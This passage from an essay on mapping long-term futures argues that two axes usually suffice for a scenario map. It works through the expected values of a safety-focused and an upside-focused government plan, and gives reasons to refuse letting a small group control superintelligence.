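Adding the three missing dimensions, even with only two values each, would turn the map's four corners into 2⁵ = 32 combinations, more than GLOBAÏA's 26 outcomes could fill. Two axes fit on a page, and a reader who thinks a dot is in the wrong place can explain why in a sentence. Özcan and colleagues also summarised their scenarios on two axes, although they had nine factors and wrote the scenarios to inform decisions. Adding a dimension is worth the complication only if it would change somebody's decision.

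Moorhouse and MacAskill's example of a government that has to choose between two plans with different chances of success can serve as a test.

| Plan | Best feasible future | Common-sense utopia | Extinction | Dystopia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-focused | 5% | 90% | 5% | 0% |
| Upside-focused | 70% | 0% | 20% | 10% |

A two-axis map puts common-sense utopia and the best feasible future in the same corner. The safety-focused plan has a 95% chance of reaching that corner and the upside-focused plan has a 70% chance, but which plan has the higher expected value depends on how much common-sense utopia is worth. On a scale where the best feasible future is worth 1, extinction 0 and dystopia −1, the safety-focused plan comes out ahead by 0.77 to 0.60 if common-sense utopia is worth 0.8. If it is worth 0.0001, the upside-focused plan is ahead by 0.60 to 0.05. The plans tie when common-sense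 utopia is worth about 0.61. For a government willing to gamble with everyone's lives, the choice would therefore depend on a difference in value that the map doesn't show.

It would not change a decision about whether to let a small group take sole control of superintelligence. The two axes already give a reason to refuse, since everyone else's wellbeing would depend on the group's goodwill. Moorhouse thinks concentrated power looks bad whether the aim is the best possible future or only an improvement on the likely one. The prospect of rulers who never die strengthens the case for refusing, and we have no particular reason to expect such a group to treat animals or digital minds better than a wider public would.
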